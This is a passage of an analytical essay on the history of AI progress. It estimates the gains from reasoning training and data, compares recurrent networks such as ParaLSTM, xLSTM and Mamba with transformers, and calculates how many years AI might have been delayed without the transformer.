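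### What reasoning training was worth

Data also matters in the post-training of reasoning models, which work through problems at length before answering. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, tried to express the benefit of reasoning models as a compute-equivalent gain. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the test scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models to pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the gain was about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, which they assume was o1's starting point.

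Ho and Berg's central estimate of the gain from reasoning models is about 10, with results between 1 and 100 across several tests and model pairs. Training the reasoning models probably added less than 20 percent to the compute used to train the models they started from. Ho and Berg think the gain on these tests was plausibly larger than that of the transformer. This holds for the statistical estimate of 8 to 10 for the transformer, but not for the much larger gains that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate.

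Part of the benefit of reasoning models comes from spending more compute on every answer. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and assumed that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. They attribute roughly half the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking. If the total gain were tenfold, each would contribute about a factor of three. This split may overstate the training's share, because the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one even with extended thinking switched off. Switching it on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20.

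The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning mainly lets models use longer reasoning productively, so developers pay for the improvement again each time someone uses the model. If he is right, measuring the improvement as a tenfold gain in training compute leaves out much of its cost.

The benefit also varied by subject. About a tenth of the tests in Ho and Berg's collection showed essentially no improvement, and a fiction-writing test showed little. Mathematics scores improved a great deal, probably because a program can check answers and so give a clear training signal.

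### Why nobody can split the gains of 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning started on small budgets. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, when leading developers often spent tens of millions of dollars on pre-training. Budgets then grew quickly, and AI progress sped up over the same period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. The first public reasoning model came out that September, so the two developments coincide only loosely. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that the speed-up may not extend to tasks where correct answers are hard to verify.

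This progress is hard to divide among compute, algorithms and data, mainly because developers are secretive. Ho notes in his review for Epoch AI that they publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to estimate a reliable trend. The only yearly figure for post-training he lists is an informal estimate of threefold from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

Better disclosure would not solve the whole problem. In reinforcement learning, much of the "data" consists of practice environments, such as copies of websites where a model learns to complete tasks. Companies pay people to build these environments, but the environments and the training method that learns from them are useless without each other. A reader of Byrnes's post made this point and cited AlphaGo Zero, whose own algorithm generated its training data.

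Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model, further complicates the accounting of compute. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. A study that counts only the small model's compute will record a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency. But the teacher has to be trained first, so distillation saves compute only on the copy and cannot by itself produce a better model than the best existing one.

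### The strong claim with a third cause

Better text weakens the strong claim about compute less than one might expect from the factor of 12. Compute for the largest language models grows about fivefold a year, so a developer limited to the text of 2019 could make up a factor of 12 in roughly 18 months, if the factor held at scale. The filtering studies suggest that the factor would shrink. The improvement also came from many collections by different groups, and losing any one of them would probably have mattered little. Researchers found much of the improvement by training models on different texts and keeping the texts that produced better models, which itself takes compute.

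Reasoning training is harder to fit into the claim. It brought perhaps a tenfold gain for little extra training compute, and several of the best models of 2025 improved without much growth in the final training run. The claim fails for these years if it counts only the compute in that run. Its defenders can also count the compute used for experiments, synthetic data and long answers, but the figures needed to test this broader version are not public.

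Their argument from timing is stronger. Millidge thinks that reinforcement learning began to work partly because ordinary language models had become good enough to solve some problems by chance, which gave the training something to reward. Ho similarly suspects that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model like GPT-2. If so, earlier growth in compute and data made the method worthwhile, and someone would probably have tried it soon after models became good enough.

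Patel and Han's experiment does not show how much the transformer itself contributed, because every recipe they tested used one. Their gain of 3.7 covers only the refinements since GPT-2, and they did not test how much the same better text would have helped a recurrent network.

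## Language models built without transformers

Without the transformer, developers would have needed another design that kept improving as they added compute. A plain LSTM would probably not have been good enough, because its loss falls too slowly. Researchers have since built better recurrent networks. At sizes up to about 7 billion parameters, these predict ordinary text roughly as well as transformers do with the same compute. The recurrent networks' main weakness is recalling exact details from long texts.

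### Why recurrent networks trained slowly

An RNN computes its memory after each word, $h_l$, from the previous memory and the new word $x_l$:

$$h_l = f(h_{l-1}, x_l)$$

In an LSTM, the function $f$ is nonlinear because the old memory passes through S-shaped curves to produce the new one. No simple formula gives the combined effect of many such steps, so the network has to compute them one at a time.

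Researchers have found two ways around this. They can make the update linear, which allows the steps to be computed in parallel, or keep the nonlinear update and solve for all the steps at once by successive approximation.

State space models have a linear update. In Mamba, the best known of them, Albert Gu and Tri Dao chose

$$h_l = A_l h_{l-1} + B_l x_l$$

Here $A_l$ controls how much of the old memory stays, and $B_l$ controls how the new word enters. Both can vary with the current word, so the network can keep a name and forget a comma, but neither depends on the old memory. Apple researchers who work on such networks explain that linear steps are associative. A computer can therefore group them in any way, just as 2 + 3 + 4 gives the same sum whether it adds 2 + 3 or 3 + 4 first.

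### A parallel scan on four steps

A method called the parallel scan exploits this. Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at zero, and at each step the network halves it and adds an input. If the four inputs are 8, 4, 2 and 1, working in order gives memories of 8, then 4 + 4 = 8, then 4 + 2 = 6, then 3 + 1 = 4.

To do this in parallel, write each step as a pair $(a, b)$, meaning "multiply the memory by $a$ and add $b$". Two steps in a row collapse into one pair:

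$$(a_1, b_1)\ \text{then}\ (a_2, b_2) = (a_1 a_2,\ a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

In round 1, every step merges with the step before it. In round 2, every result merges with the result two places earlier.

| Step | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 8) | (0.5, 8) | (0.5, 8) |
| 2 | (0.5, 4) | (0.25, 8) | (0.25, 8) |
| 3 | (0.5, 2) | (0.25, 4) | (0.125, 6) |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | (0.25, 2) | (0.0625, 4) |

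Because the memory started at zero, the second number in each final pair is the memory after that step: 8, 8, 6 and 4, as before. The chip does all the merges in a round at once. Doubling the length of the text adds only one round, so a passage of 2,048 tokens takes 11 rounds instead of 2,048 steps. This simple version does more arithmetic in total, but the extra work adds little time on a chip that would otherwise be idle.

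An LSTM cannot use the trick directly because two consecutive steps that use S-shaped functions don't combine into one step of the same kind. The description of the merged step would grow with each round of merging.

### Newton's method and ParaRNN

In *ParaRNN* (2025), Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple kept the nonlinear update but changed how the computer solves it. They treated all the memories in a passage as unknowns in one large system of equations, with one equation $h_l = f(h_{l-1}, x_l)$ for each word. They first made a rough guess at every memory at once by applying $f$ to each word as if nothing had come before it. They then improved the guesses with Newton's method, which approximates a curve with a straight line near the current guess.

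Let $r_l$ be the amount by which the current guess misses its equation, and $J_l$ the slope of $f$ at that guess. The correction $\delta_l$ then satisfies

$$\delta_l = J_l\,\delta_{l-1} + r_l$$

The equation for these corrections has the same form as Mamba's update, so a parallel scan can solve it. The computer adds the corrections to its guesses and repeats the process. After three rounds, the memories matched those from a step-by-step calculation almost exactly, in both untrained and trained networks. Some designs may not converge as quickly. In the worst case, Newton's method needs as many rounds as the passage has words, which would make it useless here.

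The method also limits the design of the network. In an ordinary LSTM, every number in the memory can affect every other number, so each $J_l$ is a large table, and the computation needed to multiply two such tables grows with the cube of the memory's size. Danieli's team therefore simplified the LSTM, and a related 2014 network called the GRU, so that each memory cell depends only on its own past. Other layers mix the information afterwards. The resulting networks, ParaLSTM and ParaGRU, lack some of the abilities of the originals.

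The main result is a speedup of up to 665 times over step-by-step computation, measured on the recurrent part of the network alone and on sequences of at most 512 steps. Because 665 is greater than 512, the parallel version finished the whole sequence in less time than the step-by-step version took for an average step, so some of the gain must come from more efficient code.

Training times for whole models are more informative. At 7 billion parameters, one training step took 520 milliseconds for a transformer, 613 for ParaGRU (18 percent longer) and 715 for ParaLSTM (38 percent longer). The transformer was fastest at all four sizes tested, but slowdowns of 18 to 38 percent would not have stopped anyone from training large recurrent networks. The passages were 2,048 tokens long, and longer ones would have slowed the transformer more than the recurrent networks.

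All the models trained on the same collection of text. These are their perplexities, where lower is better:

| Parameters | Transformer | ParaLSTM | ParaGRU | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.40 | 18.56 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 | 13.20 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.87 | 10.92 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 | 9.19 | 8.62 |

The adapted LSTM, ParaLSTM, did worse than the transformer at small scale and better at large scale, the opposite of what Gundlach and colleagues found for plain LSTMs. The largest ParaLSTM had 32 layers and took about $5.6\times10^{21}$ FLOP to train, more than 50,000 times as much as the largest LSTM in their experiment, which had one layer. The result supports the suspicion that a better-built LSTM would have a steeper scaling curve.

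The transformer in this comparison seems to have been weak, so the result does not establish that the LSTM is now the better design. A simple power law through the smallest and largest models gives a scaling exponent of about 0.051 for ParaLSTM and 0.042 for the transformer, whereas Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.05 for transformers. Danieli and colleagues tried only three learning rates for each model at each size, and they remark that their recurrent models trained more smoothly than the baselines. A better-tuned transformer might have closed the gap.

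Scores on standard tests give a similar picture. The figures are percentages of correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Test | Transformer | ParaLSTM | ParaGRU | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 34.30 | 37.46 | 39.68 | 40.02 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 62.98 | 62.47 | 65.85 | 69.78 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 40.00 | 42.20 | 42.20 | 42.20 |
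| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 61.48 | 57.70 | 61.40 | 65.19 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 74.97 | 75.19 | 76.66 | 76.66 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 23.12 | 25.31 | 25.29 | 26.61 |

None of these models scored much above 25 percent on MMLU, which is what a model would get by guessing, since each question has four options. On the other five tests, Mamba2 came first or tied for first. ParaLSTM beat the transformer on three of the five and clearly lost only on WinoGrande.

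### xLSTM, Mamba and RWKV at their largest sizes

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) makes a more thorough comparison. The team trained 672 models with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, using up to $8.5\times10^{22}$ FLOP for a single run. About half were transformers similar to Meta's Llama 2, and the rest were xLSTMs, a modern revision of the LSTM. The team had an interest in the outcome because it includes Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and several members work for NXAI, the company behind xLSTM.

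The version of xLSTM in this study has a linear memory update. Each layer keeps a table of numbers, $C$, and updates it for each word by

$$C_l = f_l\,C_{l-1} + i_l\,v_l k_l^T$$

where $k_l$ and $v_l$ are a key and a value, as in a transformer, and $f_l$ and $i_l$ are gates for the old table and the new word. Apart from the gates, this is very close to the network that Schmidhuber described in 1991.

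xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget Beck and colleagues tested. They explain that when each budget was divided well between model size and data, both designs reached about the same loss for a given number of parameters, but xLSTM's recurrence takes less arithmetic than attention, so the same budget could train a bigger model. Its advantage therefore grew with passage length, though it was already ahead at 2,048 tokens.

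The scaling exponents are slightly less favourable to xLSTM. With 22 training tokens per parameter, the loss fell with compute at an exponent of 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM. These fits use the whole loss, while Gundlach and colleagues first subtracted an irreducible part, so the exponents are not comparable with theirs. If the difference of 0.003 is real, a thousandfold increase in compute would improve the transformer's loss by about 2 percent more than xLSTM's. At these slopes, reducing the loss by an extra 2 percent takes roughly 1.5 times the compute. This factor is far smaller than the gains in the hundreds that Gundlach's team extrapolated for the transformer over the plain LSTM.

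The xLSTM runs by Beck's team are probably the best evidence that something other than attention could have made use of the growth in compute, up to a point. The largest run used more than six times the compute that Gundlach's team took as typical of the biggest runs of 2023. By Epoch AI's estimates, though, GPT-4 used about 250 times as much compute as that xLSTM run, and Grok 4 about 6,000 times as much. Beck's team also measured only loss, not reasoning or recall from long texts. A model can have a good average loss and still fail on the few words that depend on a detail much earlier in the text.

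Other teams have reached similar sizes with other designs, so the result doesn't depend on one laboratory or one kind of recurrence. In 2023, the independent designer Bo Peng and his collaborators trained RWKV, another recurrent network that can process a training text in parallel, with up to 14 billion parameters. They reported that it performed about as well as transformers of similar size. In 2024, Jingwei Zuo and colleagues presented Falcon Mamba as the first competitive language model with 7 billion parameters and no attention. Beck and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which Xuyang Shen and colleagues tested several designs whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, and found that they scaled as well as transformers.

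### Exact recall from long texts

All these networks share the old LSTM's limitation of a fixed-size memory. Suppose a text lists 10,000 people with random seven-digit telephone numbers, followed by a question about one of them. A network that reads the list before the question must store about 23 bits per number, or about 230,000 bits in all. The storage needed grows in proportion to the list, so a fixed memory will lose part of a long enough list, however well the network is trained. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier word, so its storage grows with the text.

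In practice, recurrent networks have difficulty long before they reach this theoretical limit. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes tests that require a model to retrieve a fact stated in its input after a stretch of background text. Models with linear recurrences were less reliable at this than transformers of the same size, even with only about 4,000 tokens of relevant background, which is short by current standards. The experiments couldn't establish whether the models failed to store the fact or stored it but failed to read it back.

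A much smaller experiment makes the trade-off visible. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Danieli and colleagues trained single-layer networks on artificial tasks with sequences of 100 symbols:

| Network | Copying earlier symbols | Parity (is the number of ones odd or even?) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 53% |
| Mamba2 | 55% | 52% |
| ParaLSTM | 67% | 100% |
| Ordinary LSTM | 100% | 100% |

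The transformer copied perfectly but did no better than guessing on parity, which is easy for a network that updates a nonlinear memory one symbol at a time. The ordinary LSTM solved both tasks, so its memory was large enough for sequences this short, and ParaLSTM's failure at copying came at least partly from the simplifications that made it fast to train. On a harder tracking task, the ordinary LSTM again scored 100 percent, ParaLSTM 38 and the transformer 28. These are toy networks, and models with many layers can work around some of these failures.

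### Hybrids

The usual remedy for poor recall is to keep attention in some layers and use a recurrence in the others. A hybrid with attention in eight of its 32 layers stores a quarter as many keys and values as a full transformer of the same shape, but can still look up an exact word. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes a trade-off in which more attention layers preserve precise matching, while fewer make the model more efficient to run. It also matters which layers keep attention, because replacing the wrong ones can damage the model. A 32-layer model with eight attention layers has about 10.5 million possible arrangements.

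Many developers have now built hybrids. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Griffin, Samba, Zamba, Falcon-H1 and Jet-Nemotron, among others. *HydraHead* (2026) cites two large projects from that year. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super combines Mamba layers, attention and mixture-of-experts, and Olmo Hybrid belongs to the same series of open models as OLMo-2. A 2024 study by Michael Poli and colleagues had already found that hybrids can improve on pure transformers.

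*Physics of Language Models* also reports on several kinds of hybrid model, trained with attention and linear layers in sequence or side by side. None of them became reliable at reasoning that takes two steps from one stated fact to another. The paper reports only this outcome, without scores for the hybrid runs.

The success of hybrids is mixed evidence for the strong claim. It suggests that a large model needs much less attention than a transformer has, but developers who want exact recall still keep some. Attention would have been available without the transformer, since LSTM translators were already using it before 2017. The most important substitute is probably a parallel recurrent network with a few attention layers, roughly like today's hybrids.

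### Convolutional networks for images

Image recognition offers a cleaner test because the older design, the convolutional network, remained in use. Google researchers cut pictures into small patches and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reports that this vision transformer needed a half to a quarter of the compute that convolutional residual networks needed to reach the same performance. Many researchers concluded that convolution could not keep up at large scale.

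Later work removed most of that advantage. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a purely convolutional network that competed well with leading vision transformers. Researchers had examined most of its design choices separately over the previous decade but had not combined them, much as nobody had combined the available improvements to LSTM translators before 2018.

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues then tested convolution with far more compute. They trained networks on about four billion labelled images, with budgets from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU v4 chips, and found that loss followed a scaling law. After further training on ImageNet, the networks matched the published results of vision transformers with comparable budgets, and the best one classified 90.4 percent of the pictures correctly. Smith and colleagues did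 not retrain the transformers themselves, so small differences could have gone unnoticed.

In vision, then, other architectures could replace the transformer with at most a few times the compute, and perhaps with no extra compute. This applies only partly to language. Convolution suits pictures because neighbouring parts usually belong together, but a word in a text may depend on another word thousands of places earlier.

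### What these designs owe to the transformer

The main objection to this evidence is that the recurrent networks came after the transformer and borrowed from it. For ParaLSTM and ParaGRU, Danieli's team took a recent transformer and replaced its attention with a recurrent cell. They kept the feed-forward layers, the shortcuts around them and most of the scheme for setting the starting parameters. They also used a modern optimiser, a filtered web collection and the Chinchilla rule, and added a short convolution and a gate from Mamba. In their single-layer tests, ParaLSTM, ParaGRU and Mamba2 could not solve the retrieval tasks without such additions.

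xLSTM likewise alternates its recurrent layers with the same kind of feed-forward layer that transformers use, and both designs in Beck's study followed one training recipe. Some hybrids owe even more, because their developers start from a finished transformer and convert part of it. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats this conversion as a search for the layers whose attention matters least to later performance. A developer without transformers would have had nothing to convert.

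These experiments show that a recurrent cell can replace attention in a design that thousands of people have refined, but not that anyone would have developed the rest of that design without the transformer.

But many of the borrowed parts are old, which weakens the objection. Residual shortcuts date from 2015. Danieli's team trace the parallel scan to work published in 1986 and 1990, and they cite a 2016 paper by James Bradbury and colleagues as an earlier example of a recurrent network that could run in parallel. Good web text helps any language model. Developers' refinements to transformers after 2017 brought only a small gain in Gundlach's experiments, so borrowing them cannot explain why modern recurrent networks do so much better than plain LSTMs. The layout of the 2017 transformer block probably matters more, but it is hard to say how much because nobody has trained a large recurrent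 network using only what researchers knew in 2017.

The comparison may also be unfair to the recurrent networks, which have had far less tuning and hardware support than transformers. On balance, the later designs are strong evidence that large language models were possible without transformers, but much weaker evidence about when somebody would have built one.

### A wager on transformers

Two researchers have an open bet on whether another design will overtake the transformer by 1 January 2027. Jonathan Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on that date, and Sasha Rush, whose work includes state space models, bet against him.

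Forecasters disagree widely about the wager. Traders in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market that copies the wager's wording, put Frankle's chance of winning at 56 percent in August 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. On Metaculus, 19 forecasters gave a nearly identical question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), a probability of 98 percent in October 2025. Since nearly all leading language models still use attention, the higher figure looks closer to the truth.

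Some of the disagreement may be over what counts as "Transformer-like". A commenter on Manifold asked how the market would treat hybrids such as Jamba, which mixes Mamba layers with attention. If hybrids count, Rush can win only if attention disappears almost entirely from the best models. Another trader gave up a bet against transformers because they expected researchers to work on reinforcement learning instead of new network designs. In that case, transformers could keep their lead mainly because few people are still trying to replace them.

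## How much later AI would have arrived without transformers

Guesses about how much later language models would have arrived without the transformer run from a few months to decades. Much of the disagreement arises because people who remove the transformer from history imagine different histories. There are three main ones:

- In the missing-paper world, Google's researchers never write "Attention Is All You Need", but they and others go on working on attention.
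- In the add-on world, language networks keep a recurrent core and use attention only to look things up, as translators did in 2016. Nobody builds a network mainly out of attention.
- In the no-attention world, nobody thinks of attention at all, so developers have only recurrent and convolutional networks.

Very little would have changed if only the transformer paper had been missing. Facebook released a parallel translator with attention a month before the transformer, and replacing its convolutions with more attention would have made it nearly a transformer. A world where attention remained an add-on to other networks is less plausible, because several groups were already removing the recurrence from language networks, and all of them would have had to stop before relying mainly on attention. A world without attention would also have to lack the 2014 translation work in Montreal and the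 memory networks that Facebook developed at about the same time.

If attention had remained an add-on to recurrent networks, language models might still have been quite good. *Language Modeling on One GPU*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a recurrent network that Stephen Merity built with a single attention head (one set of attention weights, where transformers use many). The network nearly matched the best published results after less than 24 hours of training on one GPU. Merity wanted a model he could train on his own computer, so his result doesn't show how such a network would perform with a million times the compute.

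Even in a world without attention, researchers might eventually have invented it, because one route to it doesn't depend on recurrent translators. *You Could've Invented Transformers*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, starts this route with a convolution that slides one fixed pattern detector along the text, then makes the detector vary with the words it is applied to. The next step is attention, which uses the words themselves to compute how much weight to put on every other word when processing each one. Gwern calls this "the single trickiest step" and suggests that an inventor might first try a crude version that picks out only a few words. The route is easier to see in hindsight, though. One of its intermediate steps, a network called MLP-Mixer that combines all positions using fixed weights, appeared only in 2021. Gwern argued that year that researchers reached such designs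 by asking how much of a transformer they could remove.

### Gwern and Christiano

In a 2021 online debate about whether AI would advance gradually or in sudden jumps, Gwern and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also argued about what would have happened without transformers. Christiano, who expected gradual progress, had said that the step from the LSTM to the transformer was quantitatively too small to count as a jump.

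Gwern replied that the step had decided whether language models could grow at all. He wrote that people had hardly ever built LSTMs with more than 100 million parameters, because LSTMs stopped improving much beyond that size. (Google's 2016 language model was one of the few exceptions, with about 150 million in its LSTM layers alone.) He cited the comparison by Kaplan and colleagues and the study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol. He imagined OpenAI spending $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3, getting poor results and stopping. Google, Facebook and the Chinese laboratories would then never have started their own large projects, and the field would have reached a plateau, as aviation did after forecasters in the 1950s had projected ever-rising speeds. He thought that "nothing" would have happened without transformers, and that anyone could confirm this by looking, since no better recurrent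 network had turned up.

Christiano agreed that transformers were a big deal but called this a bad guess at what would have happened without them. The outcome depends on what other researchers would have tried and how well it would have worked, which nobody can observe. By 2017 researchers commonly used attention, introduced in 2014, together with LSTMs. Christiano asked whether Gwern was imagining a world where everyone had ignored attention, or one where everyone used it for translation but nobody applied it within a single text. He said he might agree with Gwern about the consequences in some of these worlds while finding the worlds themselves implausible. He offered to bet on the matter.

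Gwern's argument fits the no-attention world best, because the LSTMs that Kaplan and colleagues trained had no attention. Their poor scaling is weak evidence about recurrent networks with attention. Christiano was thinking of worlds in which attention was already available. The two disagree less about plain LSTMs than about how quickly other people would have found something better.

The evidence since 2021 mostly supports Christiano. Recurrent networks with 7 billion parameters now predict ordinary text about as well as transformers of the same size, so recurrence itself did not stop working at 100 million parameters. The lack of good recurrent networks in 2021 doesn't prove much either, because most language researchers had switched to transformers soon after 2017. But the new networks came at least six years after the transformer and borrowed from it, so they don't refute Gwern's claim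 about timing. They also don't refute his point about money, which concerns whether anyone would have paid to look for a better network.

Gwern made a related case in another comment, quoted in Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Matthew Barnett had pointed out that the GPT models mostly continued the existing trend on Penn Treebank, an old test of word prediction. That might mean the transformer was only the next step on a path the field was following anyway. Gwern answered that progress consists of stacked S-shaped curves, or sigmoids, and "if the next sigmoid doesn't show up, progress doesn't happen". His example was Go, where programs based on tree search alone had stagnated before AlphaGo and still could not match human champions in 2021.

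The Penn Treebank trend would look the same whether many researchers were about to extend it or it would have stalled without one group at Google.

The same comment also notes that a modest change in the score separated a useful model from a toy, and that nobody at OpenAI could have said in 2015 that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters. This matters more for the length of the delay. A developer with only LSTMs would have watched the loss fall slowly without knowing that lowering it further would produce anything valuable, which makes it more plausible that funding would have stopped.

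### From a gap in compute to a number of years

If nobody finds a substitute, developers can still match the transformer by waiting until they can afford more compute. The wait depends on the gap, meaning how many times more compute the older design needs, and on how fast compute grows:

$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\ln(\text{gap})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth in compute})}$$

Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for notable models. At that rate, a 4.1-fold gap takes one year to cover, and a gap of about 17-fold (4.1 × 4.1) takes two. Their 77-fold gap at 2017 compute takes 3.1 years, and their 352-fold gap at 2023 compute takes 4.2 years. These delays and all those below are new calculations from published gaps and growth rates, and no study has tested them.

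In Gwern's scenario, companies see no reason to raise their budgets, so compute per training run grows only as fast as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The scenario therefore needs a second column.

| Compute needed without the transformer | Where the gap comes from | Delay if compute grows 4.1 times a year | Delay if budgets stay flat |
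|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Improved LSTM translator of 2018, in GPU time | 6 months | 1.7 years |
| 8.4 times | Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate | 1.5 years | 5 years |
| 77 times | Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 compute | 3.1 years | 11 years |
| 352 times | Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 compute, older advice on model size | 4.2 years | 15 years |
| 1,300 times | The same with a well-divided budget | 5.1 years | 18 years |

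This table covers much of the dispute between Gwern and Christiano. Gwern loosely extrapolated the speech results to the scale of GPT-3 and estimated that the transformer's advantage was only about sixfold, though he considered this a lower bound. If budgets are growing, a sixfold gap delays progress by little more than a year. A plateau lasting decades would require both a large gap and flat budgets.

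The exact growth rate matters less as long as it stays high. At the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models, closing a 77-fold gap takes 2.7 years and closing a 352-fold gap takes 3.6 years.

Converting the gap into years also shrinks the uncertainty about it, because the formula uses logarithms. Gundlach and colleagues found a range of 485 to 35,860 for their total gain, which includes later refinements as well as the transformer. That range corresponds to a delay of 4.4 to 7.4 years. In a harsher test, they changed the exponents without making the curves match the losses they had measured. The total then ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, which is too wide to be a useful estimate of efficiency, but even that range corresponds to a delay of 2 to 10 years.

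### Why these delays may be too short

An LSTM falls further behind as the transformers it has to match grow larger, so no single figure describes the gap. The fitted curves show how much the gap grows. The next table uses the curve for the 2017-style transformer with a well-divided budget, because the question is about that design, not later refinements.

| Transformer to match | Its compute | Gap | Compute the LSTM needs | Delay at 4.1 times a year |
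|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big translation model of 2017 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ FLOP | 175 times | $4\times10^{21}$ FLOP | 3.7 years |
| Large run of 2023, as Gundlach and colleagues define it | $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP | 1,400 times | $1.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP | 5.1 years |
| A run with GPT-4's compute | $2.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP | 16,000 times | $3.3\times10^{29}$ FLOP | 6.9 years |

(The middle row gives 1,400 rather than 1,300 because the published exponents are rounded.) If the LSTM had to match a modern transformer instead, the delays would be five months to a year longer.

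A simple estimate of the delay comes from the ratio of the exponents, 0.067 to 0.089, or about three quarters. For the same growth in compute, a field limited to plain LSTMs would progress at about three quarters of the speed, so it would take a year and four months to match one year of progress with transformers. The delay therefore grows by four months for every year of transformer progress that the LSTMs have to reproduce.

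The calculation stops being believable in the last row of the table. Matching GPT-4 would take a run about 670 times as large as Grok 4's. Even after seven years of improvement in chips, it would cost about a thousand times as much as training GPT-4 did, for a model no better than GPT-4. Investors might well have refused long before costs reached that level. A plain LSTM would also have left much of a big cluster idle, which a count of FLOP ignores. Without attention, then, a model as good as GPT-4 would become technically possible after roughly seven years, but it might have arrived much later or not at all.

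### Why they may be too long

These figures assume that researchers would have kept using the plain LSTM, but they had better options even in 2017. The improved LSTM translator, which had attention, needed at most about twice the big transformer's GPU time, and a twofold gap means a six-month delay. That model was well suited to translating single sentences, so the gap for general language models would probably have been wider. Modern recurrent networks need little or no more compute than transformers to predict ordinary text equally well. With one of those, compute would have caused almost no delay, and the remaining delay would have been the time needed to invent the network.

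The delay would last until compute grew enough to cover the gap or someone found the transformer or a good substitute, whichever came first.

Suppose someone invents the transformer in mid-2019, two years late. If companies kept their language budgets flat until then, developers would start from where they really were in 2017, except that each dollar would buy about twice as much compute. They would then repeat the real history about two years late, with GPT-3 arriving in 2022 instead of 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2024 instead of late 2022. If budgets had kept growing, developers could start with 17 times the compute of 2017. They would catch up faster, although they would still have to learn how to train transformers well.

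In this scenario the delay is at most about two years, whether the gap is 77 or 16,000. Covering any gap above 17 with more compute would take longer than that, so the exact size of a larger gap doesn't affect the delay. Researchers have measured the gap with some care, but if research continues, the delay depends more on the time to rediscovery, which no experiment measures.

### How long rediscovery might take

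Forethought's argument that compute growth would eventually make even a badly built transformer an obvious winner points to a short wait.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the efficiency lead of their modern transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year as compute grows along its trend. At that rate, a 77-fold lead in 2017 would become roughly 200-fold in 2019 and 890-fold in 2022. A first version of the transformer that wasted nine tenths of its compute would still be nearly 8 times as efficient as an LSTM in 2017, roughly 20 times in 2019 and 89 times in 2022.

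But these leads appear only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method of this kind can bring modest gains in small tests, and that some methods might even make small models worse before helping large ones. At about $10^{15}$ FLOP, their transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. The same wasteful version would have been slightly less efficient than the LSTM at that scale, and a student with one graphics card might have dropped the idea. The people most likely to notice its advantage were at places like Google, where a test could use $10^{18}$ FLOP or more.

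Forethought's argument also depends on compute continuing to grow. With flat budgets, the lead would grow by only about 15 percent a year, so Gwern's plateau would have slowed the discovery that could have ended it. But big machines had uses besides language. AlphaGo Zero used about two thirds as much compute in 2017 as GPT-3 used in 2020, so a language researcher at Google with a promising result could have asked for hardware that already existed.

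In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander estimates how long future AI paradigms will take to arrive. He is responding to people who think that human-level AI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so something equally important should take about nine more years, with a one-in-four chance that it arrives within three. An advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, should take about sixteen years, with a one-in-four chance that it arrives within five.

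The same rule can be applied to 2017 with the transformer removed. The previous landmark on Alexander's list is deep learning, seven years earlier, which gives a one-in-four chance of an equally important idea by late 2019, an even chance by 2024, and a one-in-four chance that it takes until 2038 or later. If attention in 2014 counts as the last landmark, the dates become 2018, 2020 and 2026. The rule is a weak guide because adding one landmark moves the middle estimate by four years, and because it ignores how close researchers already were in 2017. Alexander treats the rule's estimates as upper bounds because the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

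His argument about what happens when an old method stops working is stronger. Companies have little reason to risk money on new designs while the current one still improves with more compute. If it stops improving, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, and then scaling resumes. He also thinks that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which a later paradigm wouldn't have to repeat because the big clusters now exist.

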